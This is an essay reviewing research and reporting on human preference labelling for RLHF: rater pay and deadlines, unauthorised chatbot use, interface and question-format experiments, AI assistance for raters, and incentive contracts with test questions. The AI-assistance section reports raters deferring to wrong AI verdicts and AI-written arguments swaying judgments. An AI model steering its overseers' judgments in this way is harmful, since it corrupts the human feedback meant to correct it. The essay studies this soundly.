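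The commentary *Better pay, clearer guidance* argues that developers have an economic incentive to pay annotators more and give them clearer instructions. It compares rules with standards. For the dice question, a rule might be that a response with a wrong final answer always loses, while a standard might be to choose the more helpful response. The rule reduces confusion about the criteria but leaves less room for the teacher's view that a student learns more from the explained method.

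### Deadlines and unpaid time

About 69% of the survey's respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of these workers said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% sometimes skipped or escalated tasks because they lacked time, and 33% did so every week. Skipping a task avoids a careless label, but if raters mostly skip long or difficult pairs and nobody else labels them, the dataset will contain too few such pairs.

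The Guardian heard similar complaints from ten current and former GlobalLogic employees who rated Google's AI products. They had become disillusioned with working in isolation, ever tighter deadlines and a product they considered unsafe, according to the article, which casilli.fr reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (2025). One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Another, Sawyer, had ten minutes for each of dozens of tasks a day, and said the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks.

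The PreferRead raters spent about a third of a second on each word. At that rate, two 500-word responses would take between five and six minutes to read. A 15-minute limit would leave nine or ten minutes to read the prompt, check the facts in both responses and decide on the ratings. A ten-minute limit would leave less than five. Raters could read everything within ten minutes, but they would probably have to accept many of the claims without checking them.

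Some vendors also tie pay to the timer. A Telus worker said that if he spent ten minutes on a video with a five-minute allowance, he was paid for five. At the survey's median wage, that would halve his pay to $7.50 an hour. He said this made it harder to be accurate. The former worker said that on some Outlier projects, a task expired when the maximum time ran out and the worker got nothing for it. These rules penalise careful raters who need more time, while raters who guess quickly lose nothing unless a quality check catches them.

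Much of the job is unpaid even for workers who keep to the limits. Only 30% of respondents said they got paid for time when no tasks were available. For training, 26% received no pay, including 56% of independent contractors and 10% of full-time employees. (AWU-CWA and TechEquity give 25% for employees as a whole, but the 26% total makes more sense if that figure covers only part-time employees.)

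Job advertisements support the complaints about pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes UK advertisements in which Outlier offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour and warned that rates could be even lower during onboarding.

Unpaid training may add to the confusion. A WeLocalize rater in Ohio said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it to avoid paying for it. Workers then have a financial reason to skip training that explains the task.

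A writer for The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, recalls that late one night, during another unpaid training session, "My brain and body wouldn't let me even read the instructions." Someone that worn out might have rated responses without understanding the guide and produced bad labels, but this writer stopped in frustration and no longer works for the company.

Other workers can't afford to quit. Of the respondents who had been suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months, with no formal way to appeal, until a manager intervened. The worker suspected that an automated system had flagged the account for no good reason. At another vendor, Digitive, the person in charge of Google rating projects told workers in a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job." Workers had reason to fear losing their jobs.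 Google laid off 200 contractors who worked on its AI products, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*.

### From pressure to shortcuts

Of the workers in these accounts, only "Carol" describes every step from worrying about the rules to taking a shortcut. She is one of several AI trainers who spoke to New Scientist under false names. According to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Inbreeding in Artificial Intelligence"), she first used a language model to check her work against the project's guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. She then found it easier to run everything through the model. She now uses one model to write scenarios and another to produce the accompanying files, and feels somewhat guilty about it.

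Carol's shortcut began as an attempt to follow the rules, so a clearer guide or a way to ask questions might have prevented it. Those changes might not have stopped "Alice", who feels no guilt about using ChatGPT for training tasks. She blames poverty wages and projects that end without warning, and says that companies that want good data should offer good contracts. "Bob" used AI against the rules before he was promoted to a job detecting its use by others. He says managers' responses to AI use ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

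Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects for the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* and obtained internal documents that forbid AI use. Two of the contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three had used it and provided what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This person mentioned needing "a little boost" and feeling no joy in the job, but didn't mention confusing rules or deadlines.

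Low pay is also not a complete explanation. Some assignments reportedly pay more than $50 an hour, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, but it isn't clear whether any of the contractors who lost their jobs earned that much.

Mercor, which had employed two of the three contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. IBTimes Australia reported that OpenAI gave no detailed public reply.

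Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, said managers wanted as many data points as possible, so they told raters who didn't know something to "just ask Gemini", finish in five minutes and move on. Gemini is made by Google, whose AI Lauzon was helping to train. If Gemini is wrong about a fact, a rater who relies on it to check an answer with the same mistake will mark that answer as correct.

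Several workers at different companies describe AI use, but each gives a different main reason. The claim that short deadlines make ratings less accurate has broader support. The Telus worker makes it, as do more than half of the survey respondents who had estimated times. As early as May 2023, a worker at the vendor Appen also wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous", according to Slashdot.

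A fourth contractor, who has trained models for several AI companies, told Cox about paying no attention and choosing responses at random, or deliberately choosing the worst one. The contractor wanted to sabotage the models, so the random choices didn't come from confusion or simple disengagement, and better instructions wouldn't have helped. IBTimes Australia quotes the contractor as doubting that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, then saying "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". No one else in these accounts admits to choosing at random, and one anonymous statement isn't enough to estimate how often it happens.

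Nobody gives a reliable figure for AI use either. Alice calls it very widespread, and one OpenAI contractor says "tons" of people in a group of thousands have been caught using it.

If a rater lets a chatbot choose between two responses, the label records the chatbot's preference. This could make the data look better, because language models may agree with each other more often than people do, as they did in *TaP*. A developer who judged quality by agreement alone might therefore reward the raters who relied on chatbots.

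The warnings in the New Scientist article are about a different problem, training models on AI-generated content. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told the magazine that this can make models "collapse", or get dramatically worse. He thinks this worst case probably isn't happening, because even 10% human data would offset it. His warning applies more directly to Carol's scenarios, which are generated text, than to a choice between two responses.

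Vendors may already have the records to test whether tighter deadlines lower accuracy. GlobalLogic had an accuracy target, according to its worker in Texas, so it presumably measured accuracy. It could check whether accuracy fell more among raters whose time limit dropped from 30 minutes to 15 than among raters whose limit stayed the same. Confusion would be harder to study this way, because a rater who misunderstands the guide may be just as wrong with 30 minutes as with 15.

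## Experiments with interfaces and task formats

Raters' accounts suggest that badly designed tasks cause some bad labels. Researchers can test this by changing one part of a task and comparing the labels with those from the original. Several teams have done so, though most tests are small and only some involve choosing between chatbot responses.

### Splitting responses into single claims

To compare two long responses, a rater has to remember one while reading the other. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that lines up the matching parts. It works in three steps:

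1. GPT-4 breaks each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each, keeping the original wording where it can. A sentence about a man who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing and another about directing.
2. A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. Less relevant claims appear in lighter grey, and the rater can sort the claims by relevance.
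3. The software finds claims with similar meanings in the two responses and joins them with a line and a keyword.

The full responses stay on the screen, and the rater can hide the claims.

For the dice question, DxHF would probably link A's 49% to B's 51%, so a rater who was skimming would be more likely to notice that the answers conflict. A rater who doesn't know probability would notice too, but still wouldn't know which answer to believe.

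The researchers recruited 160 people through Prolific. Each person judged five pairs of responses with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. They chose the expected response 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (p = 0.03). The gain was 6.4 points when the researchers excluded people who gave the highest confidence rating. DxHF added an average of 18 seconds to each comparison.

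Shi and colleagues call these percentages accuracy, but the expected response is simply the one that crowdworkers chose for Anthropic's 2022 dialogues. The 61.6% is close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and its own researchers. Mistakes in the earlier labels would usually hide part of an improvement. Suppose 80% of those labels are right, and the new raters' mistakes are unrelated to the old ones. If the new raters choose the better response a share a of the time, then

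share of matches = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a)

On this assumption, the reported figures would mean that a rose from 69% to 77%.

A bigger problem is that the study used only ten pairs. If half the raters switched to the expected response on one pair and nobody changed on the other nine, the gain would be 5 points. The p-value accounts for differences between raters but not for the choice of pairs. The researchers had also removed pairs that needed specialist knowledge, where confusion would be most likely.

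The study also excluded people who took less than 10 seconds per response, so it can't show whether the interface helps raters who rush, although it was meant to help them as well as careful raters. Even among the raters who remained, the benefit might come from the extra 18 seconds and not from the claims. An ordinary display that made people wait 18 seconds before answering would test this.

Before recruiting people, the researchers had tried the idea on simulated raters. A language model scored the two responses, and the simulated rater then chose between them by the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The researchers multiplied the difference by a number β, and a lower β makes the choice more random. When β was below 2, every version that used claims beat the ordinary comparison. The formula itself may explain part of this. An ordinary comparison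 uses one score between 0 and 1 for each response, but the formula for claims adds up the scores of all the claims. With β at 1, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give the better response a 55% chance. If each response has ten claims with those same scores, the totals are 8 and 6 and the chance rises to 88%, although the rater has learned nothing new. (The paper's text calls the total an average, which would not have this effect.)

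A second study, with 36 new people, tested which features mattered. Each person made three comparisons with the full interface, three without the links and three without the grey shading, so each version received 108 judgments. The judgments matched the expected response 72, 71 and 68 times (66.7%, 65.7% and 63.0%). These differences are much too small to show that either feature improves the labels. People rated the full version as more useful, averaging 4.31, compared with 3.94 without the links and 3.81 without the shading.

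Raters' comments also don't reliably show how they worked. Several people in the larger study said DxHF made comparisons quicker, although it slowed raters down on average. Others found the extra information distracting, or wanted it only for complex questions. One warned that raters might judge the claims without reading the text as a whole. The study recorded time and choices, so it doesn't show how much people used the links or read the original responses.

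In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), some of the 19 participants said in interviews that seeing ten answers to a question helped them check one against another. But questionnaires showed no significant differences in workload or trust, whether participants saw one answer or ten, and with or without coloured highlighting of similar passages.

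### Changing the question to suit the algorithm

Reward models depend on an assumption about how people choose, such as the Bradley-Terry formula. When people's choices don't fit the assumption, researchers usually look for a better one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change people's choices to fit the assumption.

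The experiments used a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. In one version, each move loses one point, each coin earns one, and reaching the goal earns 50. Participants learned the rules, watched pairs of short paths, and chose one path from each pair.

One common assumption is that people prefer the path with more points, so each path's points serve as its score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Another is that people judge the decisions and prefer the path with less regret, so each path's score is the negative of its total regret. The regret of a move is the best total the player could have reached before it, minus the best total they can still reach after it.

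In an invented example, the goal is six moves away, so the best possible total is 44 points. Path 1 takes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for −1 point. Path 2 takes three moves toward the goal and picks up no coins, for −3. If raters compare points, there is an 88% chance that they choose path 1. But path 1 leaves the goal nine moves away and lowers the best possible total to 40, so its regret is 4. Path 2 keeps the best possible total at 44, so it has no regret. If raters compare regret, the chance that they choose path 1 falls to 2%.

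The researchers tried to push raters toward one assumption or the other, and checked whether the new labels led to reward functions that more often produced near-perfect play.

| Change to the task | Target | People in the changed group | Choices closer to the target? | Better reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the points or regret of each path | Points | 39 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
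| Train raters to calculate it | Points | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | Points | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Reword the question | Points | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Reword it in a game with chance events | Expected outcome | 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
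| | Regret | 10 | Measures disagree | Mixed |

Showing raters the points or regret is a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate them wouldn't need raters. Training raters and rewording the question are more practical. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers changed this to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage raters to count points, and to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to consider regret.

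The groups were very small in every experiment except the first. The tests also treat individual labels, about 50 from each person, as independent, so ten people's habits could produce a low p-value. The results are therefore less certain than the table suggests.

Training people to calculate regret may have tired them. Those who then switched to a new game reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned to count points. But untrained raters already chose much as the regret formula predicts, so training could change their choices less.

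Rewording a question can also have unexpected effects. In the game with chance events, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly moved raters' choices toward regret, although the wording was meant to make them consider where each path was likely to lead, including good and bad luck.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people turn their underlying values into choices, not the values themselves. That is plausible in a game whose rules everyone has just learned. However, a question about immediate outcomes is a different question from "Which path do you prefer?", not a clearer wording of it, and it helps only if the algorithm treats the answers as judgments about immediate outcomes.

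With text, it is harder to distinguish clarifying the task from steering the rater. If the developer of the dice task asks "Which response has the correct final answer?" instead of "Which is more helpful?", the rater who misunderstood "helpful" and the teacher who knowingly preferred B will both choose A. Agreement rises, but the teacher's preference is lost. Asking about correctness and preference separately would record both judgments.

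The results also don't transfer directly to chatbots. As the researchers point out, raters usually judge a single response rather than a series of decisions, so the assumptions they tested mostly give the same prediction.

### Scores or comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had crowdworkers judge 500 pairs of chatbot responses in two formats. Thirteen people scored each response on its own, on a scale of 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the two responses directly and could call them equal. The researchers combined three people's answers in each format and found that the two formats gave different results for about 60% of pairs.

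| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement therefore involves ties. Rounding may have created some of these ties, because the researchers appear to have averaged three scores and rounded the result to a whole number. Averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both become 5.

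The two formats also used different people, who might have disagreed anyway. When the researchers checked agreement within the direct comparisons, they compared a fourth person's answer with the combined answer of the other three. They gave half credit if only one of these was a tie, and got 62.7%. The same rule applied across the two formats gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%. Changing both the format and the people thus caused no more disagreement than adding one new person. Combined answers should be steadier than one person's, so the format may still have had some effect, but the 60% figure greatly exaggerates it. (Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who judged in both formats themselves, also had mismatches that mostly involved ties.)

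Bansal and colleagues suggest that people value different things when scoring responses than when comparing them, but their account of the difference is inconsistent. They report in the abstract that people gave denser responses higher scores, but in an example in the main text, people prefer the denser response in a direct comparison and penalise it when scoring.

The format made a clearer difference when people evaluated finished systems. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and had each pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. They measured how often people preferred these picks to another model's responses. When people compared responses directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the responses separately,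 the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on scores. A developer who used only direct comparisons would conclude that training on comparisons was clearly better, even though scoring showed almost no difference.

### Ties and other ways to answer

A tie option lets raters avoid choosing at random, but it also lets disengaged raters avoid comparing the responses. Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, suggest that many ties are meaningful. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% when the models were nearly equal. If people picked ties only to save effort, the rate shouldn't depend on how close the models were.

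Researchers still often discourage ties. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) instructed raters to use the tie option "very, very rarely". *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) had people compare screen designs on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, so they had to choose a side but could mark the preference as weak. Recording the strength of a preference is useful because the raters who repeated comparisons after three days were less likely to repeat a choice they had called slight.

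"Equal" and "I can't tell" mean different things. A rater who doesn't know probability may have no idea which answer to a dice problem is right, while another may think that A's correct number and B's explanation balance out. If both have to choose "equal", the developer can't tell confusion from indifference. A separate "I can't tell" option would help only if researchers record it as a distinct answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left "can't tell" answers out of their analysis.

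Asking raters to give reasons can make them reconsider their choices. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, people saw their earlier choice, wrote at least two or three sentences about it, and could then change it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters highlighted what they liked and disliked before choosing. Highlighting first seems better for catching an error, such as a wrong number in response B, because a rater who has already chosen B may simply defend the choice. But highlighting may also lead raters to give too much weight to faults that are easy to point at. Testing this would require a second group that judged the same pairs without giving reasons.

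Explicit criteria take more time and don't always help. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers created outputs of known quality levels and had people either grade them against a rubric or compare them with each other. A rubric judgment took a median of 4.73 minutes and a comparison took 1.92, yet the comparisons identified the better output more often.

The better outputs also tended to be longer. To measure the effect of length, the researchers rewrote the worse output in 300 pairs so that the longer output became the shorter one, then had people judge the pairs again. They estimate that about 66% of raters' success above chance was associated with length. For example, if raters had picked the better output 80% of the time, 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance might reflect length, and their accuracy without those points would be 60%. Comparisons may therefore have done well partly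 because they let raters favor the longer output, which tended to be the better one.

Some projects combine the two formats. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first score each response for factual support, safety and format, then compare the responses as a whole. For the dice question, the first step would show whether the rater had noticed B's mistake, and the second would show whether they preferred B anyway. Clear criteria can't remove every disagreement, though, and Omni-Reward reports that some remained under its own criteria.

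Developers can also limit the length of responses. Bansal and colleagues capped theirs at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and the preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. Shi and colleagues removed pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 30 words. Both steps make it harder to choose by length alone. But neither study tested whether such limits improve the labels, and a reward model trained only on short responses can't learn when a long answer is worth reading.

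### Advice from an AI

Some contractors secretly asked chatbots for help, but developers can also build AI help into the task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who get a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested different forms of AI assistance on a fact-checking task. Raters judged whether single sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output, while one group worked alone. The main results cover the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of these, compared with 69.3% for raters working alone.

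Only one of the nine kinds of help significantly improved accuracy overall. Raters who saw the search results and quotations, but not the assistant's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, and that difference was not significant. (The two figures for raters working alone average to about 67%, not 69.3%, so at least one of them is probably slightly off.)

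Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the assistant was right (86%), but significantly less accurate than raters working alone when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. If their overall accuracy stayed at 69.3%, they must have been right on only about 44% of the sentences the assistant got wrong. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments avoided this problem but didn't help them either.

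The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, raters' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy. Help that suits beginners may therefore not suit experienced raters.

It's less clear whether the assistant saved effort. Raters completed 25.2 judgments an hour in the first round, when nobody had the assistant, and an average of 14.2 in the second, when most groups had it. But the second round used harder sentences, which could explain the slower pace.

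In other experiments, people also followed some bad advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right but did not rise significantly when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports better results in a legal task. People followed some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from its correct ones outweighed the losses. The AI was more accurate on every requirement than people working alone, so following it was usually sensible.

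People may like AI help for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Islam and Goldwasser (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, showed annotators an AI's label and explanation for posts about vaccines. They report higher accuracy and a lower mental load, but the load was self-reported. Annotators who agreed with the AI only had to tick "yes", while those who disagreed had to choose a new label and highlight parts of the text, so the task would feel easier to someone who agreed without checking.

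Most of these tasks have right answers, so researchers can tell when the AI is wrong. Preference comparisons often have no right answer, but explanations can still change which response raters choose. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) finds that AI-written arguments sway people's judgments of how plausible an answer is. A developer could measure this influence by giving half the raters a critique that favours response A and the other half one that favours response B. If the critiques had no effect, both groups would choose A about equally often. A difference would show that the critiques had changed some labels, but the developer would need other evidence to tell whether the labels had improved.

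## Checking and paying raters

A better interface helps only raters who make an effort. If raters earn a fixed amount per task, careful reading lowers their hourly pay, as several workers said about their timers. A developer can offset this by checking some labels and basing part of the pay on the results.

### Effort as a hidden choice

Economists describe this situation with a principal-agent model. The principal, here the company, wants work done. The agent, here the rater, does the work and finds the effort burdensome. The company sees the labels but not the effort, so it can't pay for careful reading directly. It first offers a contract that bases the rater's pay on the results of a check, and the rater then decides how much effort to make.

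Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply this model to preference labels. They write η for the share of items that the rater treats carefully, and assume that the rater flips a coin on the rest. Each side tries to get the most it can:

rater's payoff = G(w) − E(η)

company's payoff = μ(η) − w

Here w is the payment, G(w) is its value to the rater, E(η) is the burden of the effort on the rater, and μ(η) is what the labels are worth to the company. A contract must leave the rater at least as well off as refusing it would, and the level of care the company wants must also be the level that is best for the rater.

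For a rater who chooses between full care and pure guessing, and who looks only at average pay, a bonus makes care worthwhile if

bonus × [P(pass with care) − P(pass by guessing)] > cost of care

Suppose reading a batch carefully takes extra time worth $10 to the rater. The company hides test questions with known answers in the batch. A careful rater gets 90% of them right and a guesser gets 50%.

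| Test questions | Pass mark | Guessers who pass | Half-careful raters who pass | Careful raters who pass | Smallest bonus that makes care pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 49% | 81% | $17.86 |
| 13 | 10 | 4.6% | 42% | 96.6% | $10.87 |
| 25 | 19 | 0.7% | 34% | 99.0% | $10.17 |

It takes at least 13 questions to keep the chances of passing a guesser and of failing a careful rater both below 5%, and 25 to keep both below 1%. Some raters are half-careful, guessing on half the items and getting 70% right overall. Telling them from careful raters with 5% error on each side takes about 40 questions.

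Raters can also adjust their effort to the test. With 13 test questions and a $12 bonus, a rater who reads every item comes out $1.59 ahead on average, and one who guesses on every item comes out $0.55 ahead. A rater who guesses on a tenth of the items, and saves a tenth of the cost, does best, coming out $1.84 ahead.

The model covers disengagement but not confusion, which a larger bonus won't fix.

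### Expert labels or repeated items

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two ways to check a rater. In the first, an expert labels some of the same pairs and the company counts how often the two agree. If a share p of people would choose the first response, and the expert would choose it with probability p_e, then

P(rater agrees with expert) = ½ + ½cη, with c = the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

On pairs that split people 70 to 30, with an expert who leans the same way, c is only 0.16. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, while a guesser agrees 50% of the time. The company would need about 420 checks to tell the two apart with a 5% error rate in each direction.

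The second method gives the rater some pairs twice:

P(rater repeats the answer) = ½ + ½(1 − δ)η

where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. With δ at 0.02, the researchers' main assumption when they simulate contracts, careful raters repeat 99% of their answers and five repeats are enough.

The researchers also estimated how many expert checks four existing datasets would require. They recruited no raters and instead took the values of p from human scores in one dataset, GPT-4's scores in another and reward models in the other two. On three of the four, even an ideal statistical test needed 100 to 500 checks to separate fully careful raters from slightly careless ones. The researchers point out that a company that can afford so many expert checks could have the experts do the labelling.

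The case for repeats depends on δ, which the researchers assumed and varied only up to 0.20. In the small study that repeated comparisons after three days, people made the same choice 68% of the time. If they were all careful, δ would be about 0.64 and the multiplier 1 − δ would be 0.36. That still beats an expert's 0.16 on pairs that split 70 to 30, but not the 0.64 that an expert reaches on pairs that split 90 to 10. (The study's tie option makes this only a rough comparison.)

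Repeated comparisons can't catch raters who always choose the longer response, so a bonus for consistency would reward them too. The model leaves these raters out, because its careless raters can only choose at random. Repeated comparisons therefore seem safer for studying raters than for deciding their pay.

### One bonus or pay for each correct answer

A company can pay a single bonus for passing the test, or pay in proportion to the share of checks that the rater passes, which economists call a linear contract. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how much worse off the company is under each than if it could observe effort directly. For a large number of checks, n, the loss shrinks in proportion to

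- 1 / √(I n log n) with a single bonus
- 1 / (I n) with linear pay

The variable I measures how informative one check is and equals c² / (1 − c²η*²), where η* is the level of care the company would choose if it could observe care, and c is 1 − δ when the company uses repeats. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss by 75% with linear pay and by about 56% with a bonus. The researchers prove that no other contract shrinks the loss at a faster rate than linear pay.

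The bonus does worse because raters respond to the test. If effort were fixed, a careful rater's chance of failing would fall exponentially as the company added checks. But a rater who passes easily can reduce their effort until the bonus is slightly at risk. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to a wide class of statistical tests. It shows that, in general, under a contract that keeps the rater at η*, the variance of the pass-or-fail result can fall no faster than 1/√(n log n).

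These results assume that raters dislike risk, that each extra bit of care is at least as burdensome to them as the last, and that each further improvement in quality benefits the company no more than the one before. They also assume that checks are independent, that the ideal level of care is between none and complete, and that payments are limited to a range wide enough to reward any effort. If raters cared only about average pay, linear pay would eliminate the loss, however few checks the company made.

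The difference between contracts may matter less than the formulas suggest. In a synthetic example by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the loss under linear pay is about 0.0123/n, where n is the number of checks, and the company's ideal payoff is about 0.30. With ten checks, the company would be within about 0.4% of that ideal.

But the example lets pay go below zero. With many checks, the contract pays roughly −0.62 + 0.83 × (share of repeated answers that match), so a rater who guessed on everything would owe the company about 0.21. No real vendor could easily collect that. In the $10 example, linear pay would have to be at least $25 times the share of correct answers, which gives a guesser $12.50 for no effort unless the company can take the same amount off the base pay. With a bonus test, a guesser who fails doesn't get the bonus.

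### Choosing the test questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that test questions should look like the rest of the work and have answers that are certain. To find such questions, they use a reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer each response, then keep the pairs whose probability is furthest from one half. Human experts can then remove bad questions. On most of the six datasets, the model's predictions for the tenth of pairs it was most confident about matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. The researchers recommend using a few dozen questions, or up to a hundred, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

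The researchers tested the idea on 90 people from Prolific, who each chose the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were test questions. For half the participants, these looked like ordinary pairs. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by answering both test questions correctly. The researchers then compared the two groups' accuracy on the other seven pairs.

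| Type of test question | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers take this as evidence that ordinary-looking questions identify good raters better. But the two gaps differ by only 4.1 points, and the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points, given 45 people per group and seven pairs each. One of the instructions also told people to pick a response about humiliating an ex on social media, when the task was to pick the safer response, so someone who failed that question may have been following the main instruction. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

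### Contested items and easy items

When test questions use contested pairs, careful raters can fail because their tastes are unusual. Suppose all 13 questions split people 82 to 18, and the company counts the majority choice as correct. A careful rater with an 82% chance of picking the majority choice on each question would fail the test 19% of the time. A rater who consistently prefers short answers, in a population that prefers long ones, could fail almost every time.

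Easy questions avoid this but may miss raters who are careless only on hard pairs. Liu, Cai and colleagues exclude contested pairs because nobody can tell a thoughtful choice on them from a random one. On the risk of missing careless raters, they argue that raters who can't recognise the test questions will treat them like all the others. That seems unlikely for someone who skims every pair, gets the obvious ones right and gives up on the rest. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the seven pairs used to measure accuracy were also clear ones.

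Written reasons are one way to check work on contested pairs, because a rater can give a good reason for an unpopular choice. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), raters completed ten training tasks, then had to justify 28% of their choices in their own words. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed multiple checks. They also removed people they suspected of using AI, since a chatbot can write good reasons too.

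*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people responses from a stronger and a weaker model and treating a preference for the stronger one as a sign of good labelling. This method needs no answer key, but people who like the weaker model's style would look careless.

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers correlate with other raters' answers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version for questions with two possible answers, in which honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score, so it suits bonuses paid for reaching a set score. But if most of the other raters choose responses by length, this kind of scheme could reward a rater for doing the same.

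### Attention checks and minimum times

An attention check tests whether someone is reading, usually by telling them which answer to select. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) warns that raters can easily spot such checks, pass them and still do the real task badly. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech, one person passed the checks but had an average kappa of just 0.13 with the other raters on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers excluded this person, who may have been careless or confused, or may have held a different opinion.

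Attentive people can also fail checks. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) gives the example of questions where the expected answer is "strongly agree", which an attentive but self-critical person may not choose. The researchers concede that their own checks may have been too sensitive.

Other checks look more like ordinary rating tasks. For *Play Favorites* (2025), researchers made deliberately bad responses by reversing the word order, deleting up to a third of the characters or attaching a response to the wrong prompt. They removed raters who repeatedly failed to mark these down and had other raters redo their work. Accuracy on these checks was above 97% in the final data, partly because that data excluded the worst raters.

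Test questions can help train raters as well as screen them. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), at least a fifth of each person's judgments were on test questions, and raters got an alert whenever they failed one. An alert can correct a rater's misunderstanding, while a bonus scheme would only pay that rater less. The researchers also discarded all the work of anyone who failed more than a set share of test questions, such as 20%. With a 20% limit and only ten test questions, this rule would remove 7% of raters who are right 90% of the time.

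Some researchers make raters spend a minimum time on a page. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) required raters to stay on the guideline page for 30 seconds before labelling 15 posts, which included two instructed checks and two hidden ones. The hidden checks were posts that every earlier rater had labelled the same way. Raters can still leave the page open without reading it. A fixed minimum also works badly for preference pairs, because they vary in length. At the PreferRead raters' pace, the two necklace answers take more than two minutes to read, while a pair of one-line answers takes seconds.

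### Does better pay improve the labels?

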